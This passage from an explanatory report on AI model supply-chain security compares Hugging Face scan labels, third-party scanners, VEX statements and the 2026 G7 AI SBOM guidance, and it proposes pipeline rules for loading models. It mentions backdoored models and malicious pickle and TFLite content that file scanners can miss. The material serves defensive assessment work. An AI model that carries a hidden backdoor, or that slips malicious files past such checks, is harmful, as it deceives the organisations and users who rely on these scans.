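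VEX also has no severity field, according to the documentation for DefectDojo, a tool for managing security findings. SecurityWeek describes a proposed extra layer that would record a flaw's real-world consequences and whether the affected component is safety-critical. This might help distinguish a model that sorts newsletters from one that controls a vehicle.

The result of the backdoor search does not fit the VEX format, because a VEX statement has to name a vulnerability and the search found none. An author could invent an identifier for "any backdoor", but "not affected" would then be a much stronger claim than the test supports. VEX also has no suitable status for untested languages and topics, since "under investigation" would be accurate only if someone were investigating them. VEX has no default status, so a missing statement does not mean that the model passed.

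### What current scan labels show

Hugging Face's labels mostly concern the first line of the example report. According to *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file at each commit and gives it an "ok" or "infected" badge. If a file has no badge, its scan may not have started, may still be running or may have failed. One unsafe file triggers a warning for the whole repository, even if users never need to load that file.

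Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that the site's check of pickle imports is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user. It also says that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, so an "ok" from ClamAV is weak evidence that a pickle file is safe.

Results from other companies appear alongside these. VirusTotal (2025), which combines many malware scanners, announced in October 2025 that it was working with Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner first looks for code in a file, then checks whether that code is malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that the "Dangerous" mark on Hugging Face may appear on harmless models and be missing from malicious ones.

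The scanners can disagree completely about the same file. In Chhabria's example, a model for reading handwritten digits, VirusTotal, JFrog and ModelScan reported no issue, PickleScan noted suspicious imports, ClamAV called the file suspicious, and ModelAudit rated it critical. Someone would have to examine what the imported code does to find out which scanner was right.

A scanner may also report "no issue" because it did not check. Chhabria describes a demonstration file in TFLite, a format for running models on phones, that contained four malicious operators. PickleScan and ModelScan do not support TFLite, and their results showed this. JFrog reported no issue, but its documentation does not list TFLite as a supported format, so it may not have examined the operators. A report should use different words for "checked and found nothing" and "could not check".

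Publishers have trouble with these labels too. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owners of a model from CIRCL, the Luxembourg response center, that predicts how severe a vulnerability is asked how to challenge an "unsafe" warning they believed was wrong. Another user could only suggest the general contact address in Hugging Face's documentation.

Some tools give more detail than "unsafe", though the detail is still about the file. According to *Hugging Face Unsafe Models*, the security company Mend labels Hugging Face's warning "Suspected Unsafe", then changes the status to "Confirmed Unsafe" or "Known False Positive" after an automated scan and a manual review. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives each type of problem its own code, such as PAIT-ARV-100 for an archive that can write files outside its folder.

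Behavioral scanners are separate products. Trend Micro's AI Scanner, for example, groups successful attacks by severity, attacker goal and technique. To compare two models, a user would also need to know how many attempts each success took.

### What official guidance covers

On May 12, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries and the European Commission published the main official guidance on AI inventories, which sets out minimum elements for an AI SBOM (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The guidance is voluntary, and ANSSI, the French agency, expects it to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

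The elements fall into seven groups: the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the Working Group recommends an identifier such as a purl, a version, a hash and a description that includes any model it derives from. It also recommends a link to known vulnerabilities, and security metrics such as robustness against manipulation. These elements supplement those for ordinary software, which CISA and its partner agencies updated on July 29, 2026, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*.

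| Line in the example report | Hugging Face's scan labels | G7 minimum elements |
|---|---|---|
| Executable content | Several scanners' results and a list of pickle imports | No dedicated element |
| Loader flaws | Not covered | Frameworks and libraries, with a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Identity | Not covered | Identifier, version, producer and hash |
| Lineage | Not covered | Part of the model's description |
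| Flaw records | Not covered | A link, which may simply lead to the provider's security page |
| Backdoor and behavioral tests | Not covered | "Security metrics", with no required test or number of trials |
| Not tested | A missing badge, which has several possible meanings | "Unknown" for a missing hash or version |

The guidance is strongest on identity, where a scan can check an entry by recomputing the hash. It is weakest on tests of the weights, since a publisher could fill in the security metrics with one favorable benchmark result and leave out the system prompt and the number of trials.

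The Working Group states that an AI SBOM needs to connect to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) suggests a similar division, in which the AI-BOM records what the system is and how it ran, the SBOM lists its software, and VEX covers the effects of known vulnerabilities. None of these has an obvious place to record that a backdoor search found nothing.

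### Would anyone read such a report?

A fair objection is that nobody will read eight lines for every model. A company with 100 models would have 800 lines to review, and developers in a hurry want a yes or no. This is probably one reason simple labels are popular.

Companies already automate decisions based on those labels. Users can get scan results through Hugging Face's API before downloading a file, according to a forum thread, *Is there any way to get model scan results*. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives a rule that rejects any model Hugging Face has not marked "SAFE". This rule would have rejected about a third of the popular pickle files that Qin and colleagues studied, mostly because of "caution" labels. It would also have accepted a backdoored model if the file looked clean.

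A company can write better rules for the lines with strong evidence:

1. Block pickle files from production servers, and send them to an isolated computer for conversion.
2. Refuse to load a file whose hash is not on the approved list.
3. Stop the application from starting if its loader has a known critical flaw that applies to the way it opens models.
4. Treat a failed scan or an unsupported format as "not scanned", never as a pass.
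5. When a model's weights match a model with a recorded flaw, run the test from the record.

The fourth rule is easy to get wrong. ModelAudit returns an exit code of 0 if it finds no issues, 1 if it finds some and 2 if the scan fails, according to its PyPI page. The sample pipeline in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration* stops on critical findings and handles warnings separately, but it ignores the exit code. If a scan crashed before saving any results, the pipeline could count no problems and let the model through.

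Under these rules, some models need extra work to convert, and an approved list needs updating whenever a publisher releases a new version. But the rules don't depend on guessing whether a suspicious import is malicious, so they avoid most of the false alarms in the base-rate calculation.

For mail-triage, the rules would handle the executable content, the loader and the identity of the files, and would start the test for the phrase. Somebody would still have to read the results of the behavioral and backdoor tests and decide what the model may do. Nathanson and colleagues learned from an earlier trial that reviewers need more than a list of answers, so they recommend explaining why each question matters, what a good answer looks like and what the reviewer should do next. They would also give model developers and the companies that run the models separate questions, because a company that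 only downloaded mail-triage cannot answer questions about the model's training data.
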